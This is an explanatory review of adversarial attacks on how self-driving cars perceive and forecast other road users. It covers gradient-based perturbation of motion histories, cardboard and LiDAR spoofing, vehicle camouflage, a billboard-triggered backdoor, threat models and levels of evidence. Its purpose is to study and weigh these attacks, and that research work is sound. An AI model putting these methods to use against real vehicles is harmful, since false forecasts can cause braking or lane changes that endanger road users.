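# Physical attacks on how self-driving cars perceive and predict the motion of other road users

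## How does a self-driving car judge where other road users will go?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software uses sensor data to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Some models need a person to supervise them, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles on their own, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other road users will have moved by the time a self-driving car reaches a given point in the road, so the software keeps forecasting where each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will be over the next few seconds and chooses the car's own path accordingly.

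A physical attack on this process tries to corrupt the forecast without breaking into the car's computers. An attacker might drive in an unusual way, place objects beside the road, change how a vehicle looks, or send signals at the sensors. The car under attack is called the victim vehicle. The vehicle whose real or apparent motion misleads it is called the adversarial vehicle, and this can be a stranger's parked car. The attacker often tries to create false motion, which is movement that the victim vehicle perceives or predicts but the other road user never makes. A parked car is the easiest example to follow, because the correct forecast is that it will stay where it is.

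### From sensor readings to a forecast

In the classical design, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), separate modules handle sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its output to the next. For their attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lou, Zhu and colleagues chose a scene in which the victim vehicle approaches a car at the roadside from the adjacent lane.

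Cameras, LiDAR and radar measure different things. A camera records colour and brightness, which is enough to read a road sign, but it does not directly measure distance or speed. A LiDAR sends out laser light and calculates distance from the reflections, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points on the surfaces around it. Radar does the same with radio waves at far lower resolution, but it keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates the ability to measure speed as "No" for cameras, "Limited" for LiDAR and "Very High" for radar.

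Two types of LiDAR differ in how they obtain speed. Ordinary time-of-flight LiDAR measures only distance and the strength of the reflection, so the software has to infer speed by comparing successive scans. The newer frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR measures speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes in the returning light. However, it measures only the radial part of an object's velocity, towards or away from the sensor. If **v** is the velocity and **r** a vector of length one along the line of sight, the measurement after correction for the car's own motion is **r** · **v**, which is zero for anything moving at right angles to the line of sight. In *AevaScenes* (2026), Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, most of whom work for a maker of FMCW sensors, call this the "zero-Doppler blindspot". They give the example of a passing bus whose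 front appears to be receding, its rear approaching and its middle standing still. Conventional car radar has the same limitation, and *Tangential Velocity Estimation Using Near-Field Automotive Radar Model* (2025) notes that systems normally overcome it by tracking the target over time.

This gap matters for the parked car. Suppose the victim vehicle is 20 metres short of it and 3 metres to one side. If the parked car were creeping into the road at 0.5 metres per second, its speed along the line of sight would be only about 0.07 metres per second. A radar reading near zero is therefore weak evidence against a false sideways drift at that distance, but much stronger evidence against false movement along the road.

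Perception turns the sensor readings into a list of objects. The detector, a neural network, draws a bounding box around each object that gives its estimated position, size and heading. In the LiDAR systems that Lou and colleagues consider, it also gives each box a confidence score. A LiDAR gets returns only from the surfaces that face it, so the detector has to infer the full extent of a parked car from a partial outline, and the box can shift from scan to scan even though the car hasn't moved. Tracking then links the boxes that appear to belong to one object and produces a history of its position, speed, acceleration and heading. Shifts in the box can give a parked car a nonzero speed in that history.

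Trajectory prediction starts from that history. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) define the task in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, at each time step the model takes the states of all observed objects over a fixed number of past steps and predicts their positions over a fixed number of future steps. On the three public datasets they used, the models took in two to three seconds of history and predicted the next three to six seconds. The forecast was longest relative to the history on nuScenes, a collection of urban recordings, where the models predicted twelve future positions from four past states.

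The simplest predictors assume that all road users will keep their current velocity. Neural networks can also take in the map and the behaviour of neighbouring vehicles, and many of them return several candidate paths with a probability for each. The planner then uses the prediction to choose the car's own path and speed. If the parked car's predicted path stays at the kerb, the victim vehicle drives past. If the predicted path enters the lane, the planner may brake, accelerate or change lanes to avoid a collision that was never going to happen.

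Some manufacturers have given up the separate stages. In an end-to-end system, one network, trained as a whole, turns sensor input into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez classify Tesla's Full Self-Driving as end-to-end from version 12, released in 2024. Such systems have fewer parts, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the difficulty of interpreting them as a serious drawback. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid, in which the company trains a model end to end but the model still outputs explicit objects and a separate layer checks each planned path. The sequence of box, track and forecast fits modular systems well and hybrids roughly. A pure end-to-end network has no box for an attacker to shift, but whether that protects it has to be tested on whole systems.

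### The drifting box

In a hypothetical example, the detector first places a parked car's bounding box correctly. Half a second later it places the box 0.25 metres too far towards the road, and after one second 0.50 metres too far. The car has not moved, but the tracker records it moving steadily sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and a constant-velocity predictor forecasts that it will keep moving towards the road at that speed.

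| Time | Where the position comes from | Distance from where the car stands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | detector | 0.00 m |
| 0.5 s | detector | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 s | detector | 0.50 m |
| 2.0 s | forecast | 1.00 m |
| 3.0 s | forecast | 1.50 m |
| 4.0 s | forecast | 2.00 m |

The forecast for three seconds after the last observation puts the car 2.0 metres from where it actually stands. The error in the last box accounts for 0.5 metres of this, and the false speed accounts for the other 1.5 metres. The error from the false speed grows with the length of the forecast, so after six seconds the total would be 3.5 metres.

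A two-metre sideways shift can be enough to put a parked car's forecast position in the victim vehicle's path. Zhang and colleagues report that an urban lane in their data is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.7 metres, so a victim vehicle in the middle of its lane has roughly one metre free on each side. If the parked car's side lies right on the edge of that lane, the forecast reaches the victim vehicle's path at two seconds and blocks a metre of it at four seconds, though the victim vehicle may have passed by then. A learned predictor also may not extend the drift in a straight line. It could predict less movement if its training data contained many parked cars whose small drifts came to nothing, or more if the data contained many cars that edged out from the kerb just before pulling away.

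### Why a large error can be harmless

Researchers usually score a forecast by two measures. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all the future steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step alone. *DeepUrban* (2026) gives them in the standard form, here for a single road user:

ADE = (1/T) · Σⱼ ‖x̂ⱼ − xⱼ‖

FDE = ‖x̂_T − x_T‖

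Here x̂ⱼ is the predicted position at future step j, xⱼ is the true position, and T is the number of steps. With one forecast position every half second for three seconds, the drifting box gives an ADE of about 1.4 metres and an FDE of 2.0 metres.

If the same box drifts towards the pavement instead, both scores stay the same, but the victim vehicle has no reason to react. Lou and colleagues note that in their own attack, a false path for a stationary car is dangerous only if it intersects the victim vehicle's planned path.

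Conversely, a small forecasting error can matter a great deal. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) simulates a car meeting another vehicle head-on and compares two wrong forecasts of the other vehicle's motion. Both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15, but one veers into the car's intended path and the other veers away. The car's planning cost, the quantity a planner tries to keep low, is more sensitive to the first forecast (0.90) than to the second (0.21). The scene is a simple proof of concept, but the asymmetry follows from the geometry, not the particular numbers.

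Zhang and colleagues address the problem by adding measures that count only the deviation in one direction (left, right, forwards or backwards). Based on their case studies, they also suggest a threshold of half a lane, about 1.85 metres. An average deviation above this will probably change what the car does, because the end of the predicted path then tends to lie in a different lane. This rule of thumb is for vehicles driving in their own lanes. The drifting box is below the threshold at 1.4 metres but still gets in the way, because a parked car starts so close to the edge of the victim vehicle's lane.

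Some predictors return several candidate paths. The usual scores for them, minADE and minFDE, count only the best candidate, but the planner may have to account for the others too. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) gives the example of a pedestrian on the pavement for whom one improbable candidate path crosses the road. That path can force the vehicle to react even though the best candidate was right.

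Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, connected a range of predictors to two planners in a simulator. They found no strong correlation between the predictors' standard accuracy scores on a fixed dataset and the safety, comfort and efficiency of the resulting drive. Their main explanation is that recorded traffic cannot respond to the car. On the road, a forecast changes what the car does, which affects how other road users move and therefore what the car must forecast next. An attack that doubles a model's ADE on recorded data thus shows that the model can be badly wrong, but not whether any car would have braked as a result.

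### Adversarial examples and the search for them

Detectors' outputs fluctuate by accident, but an attacker needs a particular kind of fluctuation, and the methods for finding one come mostly from research on image recognition. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In symbols, the model gives the right answer for an input x and a wrong one for x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack seeks a specific one, such as "this parked car is pulling out". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes these inputs as almost indistinguishable from natural data. That description suits digital images, but a physical alteration, such as a sheet of cardboard next to a car, can be plain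 to see. On a street, δ is limited more by what is physically possible and what looks ordinary than by whether people can see it.

Random trial and error is a slow way to find such a δ. Projected gradient descent is the usual shortcut. The attacker first sets the limits. Zhang and colleagues, for example, allow no point on a vehicle's path to move by more than one metre, and they keep speed and acceleration within the range of normal driving. Next comes a loss, a single number for how wrong the model's output is. The gradient of the loss shows, for every number in the input, whether raising or lowering it would make the output worse. The method takes a small step in the worse direction, pulls the result back inside the limits if it has strayed outside, and repeats. One step looks like this:

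new x = Π( old x + α · sign(gradient of the loss) )

The step size is α, and Π stands for the pulling back, or projection. (Climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks classified small pictures, so this finding is at most suggestive for driving software. The method also needs gradients, so it requires access to the inside of the model and calculations that are smooth from end to end. Lou and colleagues point out that a driving pipeline contains steps that are not smooth. An attacker without inside access has to search in some other way.

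A perturbation tuned to one exact input tends to fail when the input changes, and in the physical world the input always changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a method called expectation over transformation. The method searches for a perturbation that makes the model wrong on average across many random versions of the scene, with different angles, distances, lighting and camera noise. At each step, it samples new conditions and follows the gradient averaged over them.

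Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, an image classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave some other wrong label 16 times and labelled it a turtle twice. A printed baseball, designed to be classified as an espresso, was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. Making a perturbation work across a wider range of conditions generally requires it to be larger and more visible. No one can simulate every physical effect, so the attacker optimises over an approximation and hopes that the result works in the real world. It did for the turtle, but that test used a single classifier and still photographs. A moving car adds at least one condition that the attacker does not control, its speed. Lou and colleagues therefore used expectation over transformation to search for perturbations of the parked car's perceived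 state that would work across a range of approach speeds.

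## What must an attacker control, and what counts as proof?

Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They may assume, for example, that the attacker cannot control the victim vehicle's speed. If one attack requires breaking into the car's computer and another requires a sheet of cardboard, they can pose very different threats even when they produce the same false forecast.

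### What the attacker controls

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars, divides attacks into two layers. Physical-layer attacks change what the sensors receive, and cyber-layer attacks require access to the car's software, computer or development environment. For attacks on perceived motion, a finer division into six categories is more useful.

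| What the attacker controls | Access and equipment | Knowledge | Timing | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers inside the victim's software | A foothold in the car's computer | The format of its internal data | While the car drives | Nothing to see on the street |
| A vehicle driven nearby | A car in the same traffic, with precise control of its path | The predictor or a substitute, and where nearby traffic is heading | Within seconds, close to the victim | The car is in plain view, but its driving may look normal |
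| Objects at the roadside | Everyday objects and access to the site | How the victim's software reacts to them | Before the victim arrives | The objects are visible, but the attacker can be elsewhere |
| A vehicle's appearance | A printed covering for a vehicle | The perception model or a substitute | Designed in advance, then works as cars pass | The pattern is in plain view |
| Signals reaching the sensors | A laser, light, sound or radio source within range | The type of sensor and often its settings | As the victim passes | The equipment may attract attention |
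| Messages, maps or training data | A network channel or the developer's data | How the car or developer uses them | From moments to months ahead | Usually nothing, except a trigger if the attack needs one |

The knowledge needed to design an attack can differ from the access needed to carry it out. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) considers attackers who use cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, cars or pedestrians to make a victim's planner behave badly. These look innocent because they fit traffic law and ordinary road habits, and the attacker never touches the victim's system. The paper's tool for finding the planner's weak points needs full access to the planner's code, but it is intended for developers.

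An attacker who changes a vehicle's appearance has even less to do on the day. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) design a fixed pattern for a vehicle's bodywork. As the victim vehicle passes, its cameras see the pattern from changing angles, and the detected box drifts as if the patterned vehicle were cutting in. The threat model assumes access to the perception model, or to a substitute, and no knowledge of the later modules. However, the design process uses a planner to choose the most disruptive direction of drift, so in practice the attacker also needs at least a stand-in for the planner.

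Sending signals at a sensor usually takes more specialised equipment. Lou and colleagues explain that to fake LiDAR points, an attacker has to receive the sensor's laser pulses and send back counterfeits with an altered delay. They consider this costly and conspicuous, though they were arguing for cardboard as an alternative. Other sensor attacks in Shen and colleagues' review include using sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser and putting a translucent film on the lens. The film needs no transmitter, but the attacker has to touch the car.

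Of the 54 attacks that Shen and colleagues counted, only six were cyber-layer attacks. One planted a backdoor, a hidden response that a model learns from tampered training data, and activated it with an image on a roadside billboard. Shen and colleagues also name two channels that none of these papers had studied, over-the-air map updates and the link through which a remote operator can take control of a stranded car. A false map update could affect many vehicles at once, not just those that pass a particular object such as a cardboard box.

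### How much the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim's models, while a black-box attacker has only their outputs or a substitute model. Two-thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' review were white-box. Assuming white-box access remains common. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception, and 20 are white-box.

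Even an attack labelled "black-box" can assume that the attacker is able to query the predictor many times. Zhang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which starts with ten candidate paths and adjusts them towards the best ones found. This can take up to 100 rounds, or about a thousand trial forecasts. A passing driver can't read forecasts from another car's computer, so the attacker would need a copy of the predictor to query. Shen and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers with no access to the vehicle's internals, who either design the attack on a local model and rely on it also working against the vehicle's model, or need no model at all. Only about 9% of the attacks in their review met that standard.

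### Why alter a motion history only slightly?

An attacker who can already edit the victim's internal motion history has little need for an adversarial example. The attacker might use projected gradient descent to find subtle changes that make a parked car appear to pull out, but the same access would let them write a history in which the car is already crossing the lane, or send a false forecast straight to the planner. As Shen and colleagues note, data from a compromised module does not have to describe motion a real vehicle could perform.

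Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make a broader version of this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They ask whether an attacker would choose to fool a model when easier methods would achieve the same aim. For example, subtly altering a stop sign takes expertise and may not work on a real car, whereas knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

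A test can still be useful even if nobody would carry out the attack. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of studying how a self-driving car responds to the worst case without believing that anyone would try to make it crash. Random testing is poor at finding such cases. In an example from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate search for failures may find it.

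This reply justifies the test, but the result still isn't evidence of a practical attack. A stress test needs motion histories that real road users could produce, since a failure on an impossible history matters little for driving. A security claim also needs a way for an outsider to make the car record that history. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better search might find a failure.

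### What the attacker wants

Needless braking is the simplest goal, because the attacker only has to make something seem about to enter the victim's path. The main danger is a rear-end collision, so the harm depends on whether another vehicle is following closely.

A forced lane change is harder to arrange because the response depends on the victim's planner. Lou and colleagues' method led to planned braking in some scenes and to acceleration or a lane change in others. A collision with a third party is harder still, because that road user has to be in the wrong place when the victim reacts. Zhang and colleagues also consider the reverse deception, in which the attacker changes lanes but drives so that the victim predicts the attacker will go straight and reacts late. The attacker's own car is then the most likely to be hit.

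An attacker can block traffic without causing a dangerous manoeuvre: a car that stops for a nonexistent obstacle and stays there holds up everyone behind it. Shen and colleagues call this mobility degradation and class it separately from safety hazards. An attacker can also gain a driving advantage without causing a crash. In one of Ju and colleagues' scenarios, the victim gives up overtaking and the attacker stays ahead.

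Lou and colleagues suggest three motives for an attack, which differ in how precisely the attacker must choose a target. An attacker who wants to harm a particular person must know which car that person is in and when it will pass. One who wants to damage a rival company's reputation for safety can target any of that company's cars, and one who wants to cause a traffic jam could target almost any self-driving car.

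Gilmer and colleagues' question about easier methods still applies to several of these goals. A driver who wants the car behind to brake can simply brake. The main advantage of deception is deniability, particularly if the attacker drives lawfully and the victim vehicle appears to be at fault. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the lack of a plausible attacker as a reason to question the level of risk, even when researchers have shown that an attack works on a production system.

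### An attacker who drives and an attacker who places objects

In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker drives near the victim, chooses a period a few seconds ahead and forecasts how the surrounding traffic will move during it. The attacker then computes a misleading path and follows it exactly, perhaps using driving software. Following the path exactly is harder than forecasting the traffic well enough. In one test, attacks based on forecasts caused 95% as much prediction error as attacks based on the real movements, so forecast errors are a minor obstacle.

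Lou and colleagues criticise attacks that require driving a car along a precomputed path, arguing that a real car can't easily follow such a path and that the path is computed for an assumed victim speed. Zhang and colleagues take their limits on speed and acceleration from the recorded traffic in each dataset, so the limits vary widely. The maximum acceleration or braking along the road is about 1.5 metres per second squared for NGSIM, a set of motorway recordings, and 9.9 for Apolloscape, an urban set. The Apolloscape limit is roughly the hardest braking that ordinary tyres allow on a dry road, so a path within the limits may not look like normal driving.

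An attacker who places objects does not have to drive precisely. This attacker surveys the site in advance with a LiDAR-equipped car, computes where the objects should go and needs no live data from the victim. But the attacker must know the victim's detector, tracker and predictor models, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker needs to know only the predictor. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could obtain the models by deceiving the manufacturer's staff or by taking apart an identical vehicle. Neither team had to do this, because in their main experiments both attacked predictors they had trained themselves.

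Lou and colleagues also used the same test car for the survey and as the victim, so the attacker's LiDAR was identical to the victim's and mounted in the same position. A real attacker could come close to this by buying the same model of car, but that would be difficult if the victim were a robotaxi that is not on sale.

### Six levels of evidence

The following scale describes how close a test comes to a real attack.

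1. **Altered numbers.** Researchers change recorded positions or other internal data and run a model on the result. This can show that the model fails, but not that anyone could produce those numbers from outside the car.
2. **Simulated driving or sensor data.** Software generates the road scene, or adds an artificial object or pattern to real recordings. The result depends on how faithfully it imitates the sensors and the road.
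3. **A physical scene, processed open-loop.** Real sensors record a real object, signal or vehicle, and the driving software processes the data without controlling the car.
4. **A research vehicle driving closed-loop.** The test car acts on the corrupted data. In some tests the software controls only part of the driving, such as the steering.
5. **A production vehicle.** The target is a vehicle on sale or in commercial service, with the manufacturer's own software and safeguards.
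6. **A documented event on a public road.** The event happened outside an experiment, and there is enough of a record to establish what occurred.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset results are at level 1, and their simulator test of Baidu's Apollo driving software is at level 2. Ju and colleagues add their camouflage to recorded images by computer, which is also level 2. Lou and colleagues placed real cardboard beside a real car but fed the recordings into the driving software afterwards, which is level 3. They report that the victim vehicle braked suddenly on the road, but the braking occurred only in the path the software planned.

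A higher level is closer to a real attack, but it doesn't provide better evidence on every question. A closed-loop simulation at level 2 can show whether a false forecast leads to a collision, which an open-loop recording at level 3 cannot. The recording is better evidence that real objects can mislead a real sensor.

Only about a quarter of the attacks and defences in Shen and colleagues' review were tested for their effect on complete driving behaviour, in simulation or on a real car. One reason is that a suitable research vehicle costs about $250,000, by their estimate. Full tests matter because later modules can compensate for a detector's mistakes. The review cites an estimate that an attack on camera detection alone could succeed up to 98% of the time and still not affect tracking.

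The word "physical" in a paper's description also doesn't reliably indicate its level of evidence. Li and colleagues label 14 of their 29 visual attacks as physical, but they list only a driving simulator or a game engine as the test setting for four of those. Such attacks may be physically possible, but the evidence for them is at level 2.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is whether the event was part of an experiment. Researchers who fool a production car show that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has used it to cause harm. Classifying a real incident as an attack requires separate evidence of intent, because a car can brake for a harmless object by mistake.

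## How easily are trajectory models misled by altered data?

Researchers first tried to mislead trajectory predictors by altering numbers, the lowest of the six levels of evidence. Zhang and colleagues introduced this kind of attack for self-driving cars in 2022, and later researchers have mostly kept their set-up while trying to make the altered paths more realistic.

### The original attack

The attack adds a perturbation Δ to the recorded history H of the adversarial vehicle. Δ contains one small shift for each past position, and quantities that depend on position, such as speed, change to match. The search then looks for the Δ that makes the forecast as wrong as possible by one of six measures. Two are the usual ADE and FDE. The other four count only the error in one direction:

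D = (1/T) · Σⱼ (x̂ⱼ − xⱼ) · rⱼ

As before, x̂ⱼ is the predicted position at step j, xⱼ the true position and T the number of steps. The new term rⱼ is a vector of length one that points left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the vehicle's true path. If a forecast runs parallel to the true path and one metre to its left, D is 1 for left, −1 for right and 0 for forwards and backwards. An attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left maximises D for left, and one who wants to fake braking maximises it for backwards.

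The attack limits each shift to one metre. The vehicle's speed, its acceleration along and across the road, and the rate of change of each acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. On nuScenes, this allows accelerations of about 2.6 metres per second squared along the road and 0.9 across it. The same check covers three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch, so that the path doesn't jump where altered and recorded positions meet.

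If a candidate breaks a limit, even through one sharp kink, the attack scales down the whole perturbation. It uses H + θΔ, where θ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that satisfies every limit. For example, if the only breach is a position that has moved 1.6 metres when the limit is 1 metre, θ is 0.625, and all the other shifts shrink by the same factor.

Zhang and colleagues attacked three open-source predictors, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, on 100 random scenes from each of three datasets. They also tested a version of Trajectron++ that uses map data, which made ten combinations of model and data. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack raised average displacement error (ADE) by 167% and final displacement error (FDE) by 150% on average. Sideways attacks moved forecasts by an average of 2.03 metres and lengthwise attacks by 3.84 metres. The shift exceeded the threshold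 of half a lane's width (1.85 metres) in 62.2% of attacks, a figure that appears to pool both kinds. The share that would change a planner's decision could be lower, because a forecast that is too far forward in the correct lane is usually less alarming than one that is the same distance to the side.

The results behind these averages also vary widely between datasets. For GRIP++, ADE rose from 1.97 to 7.14 metres on the urban Apolloscape recordings but only from 7.29 to 9.24 metres on the NGSIM motorway recordings. The motorway forecasts were already poor without an attack, and the limits on acceleration there were far tighter.

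Attacks had less effect when the perturbation was smaller or had to disrupt several forecasts in a row. On Apolloscape, attacks on a single forecast with the one-metre limit raised ADE by 239%, and 53.6% of them passed the half-lane threshold. With a 0.2-metre limit, ADE rose by 86% and 27% of attacks passed the threshold. When the attack had to disrupt every forecast over three seconds, ADE still rose by 142%, but only 22% of attacks passed the threshold. The three-second results are the most relevant to driving because a planner receives a new forecast at every step and can abandon a reaction if the next forecast no longer justifies it.

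Trajectron++ had the lowest error on unaltered data, but FQA did better under attack on Apolloscape and NGSIM. FQA bases its forecast mainly on the last two positions, so changing earlier ones has little effect, whereas Trajectron++ uses the whole history, which gives an attacker more positions to exploit. The error under attack stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues deleted half or all of the surrounding vehicles.

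Attackers who could only query a model did almost as well as those with full access to it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space, since a path is only a short list of positions on a plane. Attacks designed on one model and tried on another were much weaker. Perturbations designed on other models caused 61% to 65% as much error on FQA as on the model they were made for, about 40% as much on GRIP++ and only 16% as much on Trajectron++. Around 90% of these transferred perturbations still made the forecast worse than normal, but an attacker without access to the target model can't count on a large effect.

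### Replacing statistics with vehicle dynamics

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, objected that dataset statistics are a poor guide to what a vehicle can do. Their example was the maximum acceleration in nuScenes, which is over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. The example is not quite fair, since the rule of three standard deviations gave Zhang and colleagues a much lower limit on that dataset. Their objection about sampling is more serious, because nuScenes gives only two positions per second, too few to estimate reliably how hard a vehicle accelerated or how sharply it turned.

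AdvDO therefore begins by filling in the gaps. It looks for a dense path that passes through the recorded positions and that a simple model of a car could drive. This model, the kinematic bicycle model, treats the car as though it had one front and one rear wheel. At each short time step Δt, it calculates the car's next state from two controls, acceleration a and path curvature κ:

new speed = v + a · Δt

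new heading = heading + v · κ · Δt

new position = position + v · Δt · (cos(heading), sin(heading))

The attacker then changes the controls, a and κ, instead of the positions. If the controls stay within realistic limits, the model car could follow every altered path. The equations are smooth, so projected gradient descent can adjust the controls to increase the forecast error. The loss also penalizes getting close to other vehicles and straying from the original path.

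To compare the two approaches, Cao and colleagues reran the older attack on 150 nuScenes scenes, once with its original statistical limits and once with realistic limits on acceleration and curvature. They used Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, a newer predictor built on the transformer architecture. These are the results for the versions that read a map:

| Attack | AgentFormer, ADE | Trajectron++, ADE |
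|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 1.88 m |
| Zhang and colleagues, statistical limits | 2.34 m | 2.53 m |
| Zhang and colleagues, realistic limits | 1.88 m | 1.93 m |
| AdvDO, present state unchanged | 2.23 m | 2.48 m |
| AdvDO, present state free to change | 3.39 m | 3.20 m |

Under its statistical limits, 10% of the older attack's paths for AgentFormer and 12% for Trajectron++ turned too sharply for a real car. Under realistic limits, the attack raised the error by only about 3%. AdvDO found harmful paths under similar limits, so drivable paths can still be harmful. The older search was probably at a disadvantage, since its scaling step shrinks the whole perturbation whenever one part breaks a limit. It also ran for only 30 steps here, compared with up to 100 in the original study.

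The two AdvDO rows differ in whether the altered history must end in the vehicle's recorded present state. In the stronger version, it can end with a different position, speed and heading. The forecast is still scored against the recorded future, although a vehicle that had really driven the altered path might have continued differently. Some of the measured error may therefore come from the model responding correctly to a changed situation. When the present state had to match the recording, ADE rose by 22% instead of 85% for AgentFormer and by 32% instead of 70% for Trajectron++. These lower figures are a better estimate of how far misleading past movement alone can distort a forecast.

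Cao and colleagues also showed 50 altered paths, drawn on a map, to five people with driving licences. On average, each person judged that about two of the paths broke traffic rules. This suggests that the paths look lawful on a map, but it doesn't show whether a driver could follow one accurately in traffic.

### Rejoining the original path

In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) try to connect the altered history smoothly to the real future. They argue that AdvDO's paths drift gradually away from the original, so the vehicle would have to jump back at the end. They also argue that fixed limits suit neither very slow nor very fast traffic.

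The attack has two stages. It first searches for the path shape that misleads the model most, starting from 20 random perturbations and applying only the one-metre limit. The resulting reference path may be impossible to drive. A simulated driver then follows it using pure pursuit, a method that steers towards a point some distance ahead. This distance grows with speed, so a fast vehicle makes gentler corrections. The vehicle's curvature can change only gradually, just as a real steering wheel takes time to turn. The reference path ends at the first position of the recorded future, which draws the simulated vehicle back towards its recorded path.

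Across five combinations of model and dataset, SA-Attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82%. Acceleration along its paths never exceeded 1.8 metres per second squared. In Yin and colleagues' reimplementation of the 2022 attack, about 10% of paths exceeded 6 metres per second squared, which they give as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. An attack can therefore mislead a predictor without erratic speeding up and slowing down, but SA-Attack still needs full access to the model.

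*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) also extends the perturbation to future states.

### Searching with only yes or no

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for gradients or numerical scores. Its search checks only whether each candidate path pushes the forecast past a chosen threshold. The threshold is an average error of 2 metres sideways for a fake turn and 3 metres along the road for fake acceleration or braking.

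The search works backwards compared with the earlier attacks. It starts from a heavily altered path that already fools the model and tries to bring it closer to the original. Each round has two moves:

1. A sideways step changes the shape of the path while keeping it about as far from the original as before. If the new path no longer fools the model, the search tries again with a smaller step.
2. A forward step moves the path towards the original. If this takes it below the threshold, the search shortens the step.

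The path moves along the boundary between success and failure until it can get no closer to the original. Most of the progress comes early. In one example, the distance from the original, by the paper's measure, fell from 9.48 to 1.20 metres within 24 queries and reached 0.29 after 2,007. The search doesn't enforce rules of vehicle motion, on the assumption that a path close to a real one will usually be drivable. The finished path counts as a success only if it passes a check against a vehicle model.

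With 1,000 queries per scene, between 76% and 81% of the attacks succeeded against GRIP++ and the version of Trajectron++ without a map, compared with 41% against the version with a map. In separate attacks on general accuracy, ADE rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. These multiples depend heavily on the chosen error threshold, because the search stops optimizing for a larger error once the threshold is passed. They indicate how reliably the attack reaches that threshold, not the worst error a model can make.

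As tested, the method from Li, Yan and colleagues requires a copy of the predictor, although they present it as practical because it needs only yes-or-no answers. Each answer in their tests comes from comparing the model's complete forecast with the true future path. A driver who instead treated visible braking as a "yes" would have to recreate the same traffic scene hundreds of times. In AdvDO's tests, attacks kept at least 77% of their effect when transferred between versions of the same predictor with and without a map, which suggests that a close copy would often be enough.

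The DTP-Attack results also come from tests on older predictors. GRIP++ dates from 2019 and Trajectron++ from 2020, and both were already attack targets in 2022. The newest predictor in any of these attack studies is AgentFormer, from 2021. None of the studies tested a manufacturer's current model, so their scores don't measure how vulnerable cars now on the road are.

### Altered data in a moving car

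For *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, published in May 2026, Mohan, Xie and colleagues drove an Audi Q8 through three crossings. The car had a LiDAR, six cameras and the open-source driving software Autoware, which summarised the scene in 97 numbers as the car moved. These numbers described the car's own motion, its position in the lane and up to ten nearby road users. Three neural networks used them to predict the next 20 steps of the car's own path. This task differs from forecasting another road user's motion, but the input includes much of the same information.

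Without an attack, the predicted final position was wrong by less than 0.1 metres. A single gradient step on the 97 numbers raised the error to 1.9–3.0 metres, and ten steps of projected gradient descent raised it to 5.3–8.0 metres. No network was consistently the most robust, as a different one had the smallest final error at each crossing under the ten-step attack.

Mohan and colleagues limited the change to any number to 0.05, but they applied this limit to the raw values without adjusting for what each one measured. A change of 0.05 metres in the position of a nearby car is negligible, but the same change in lane curvature, if the unit is the usual one per metre, turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack could also change the entries for whether an object exists and what type it is, giving them fractional values that the perception software would never produce.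 Some of the large errors may come from such changes, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the rest.

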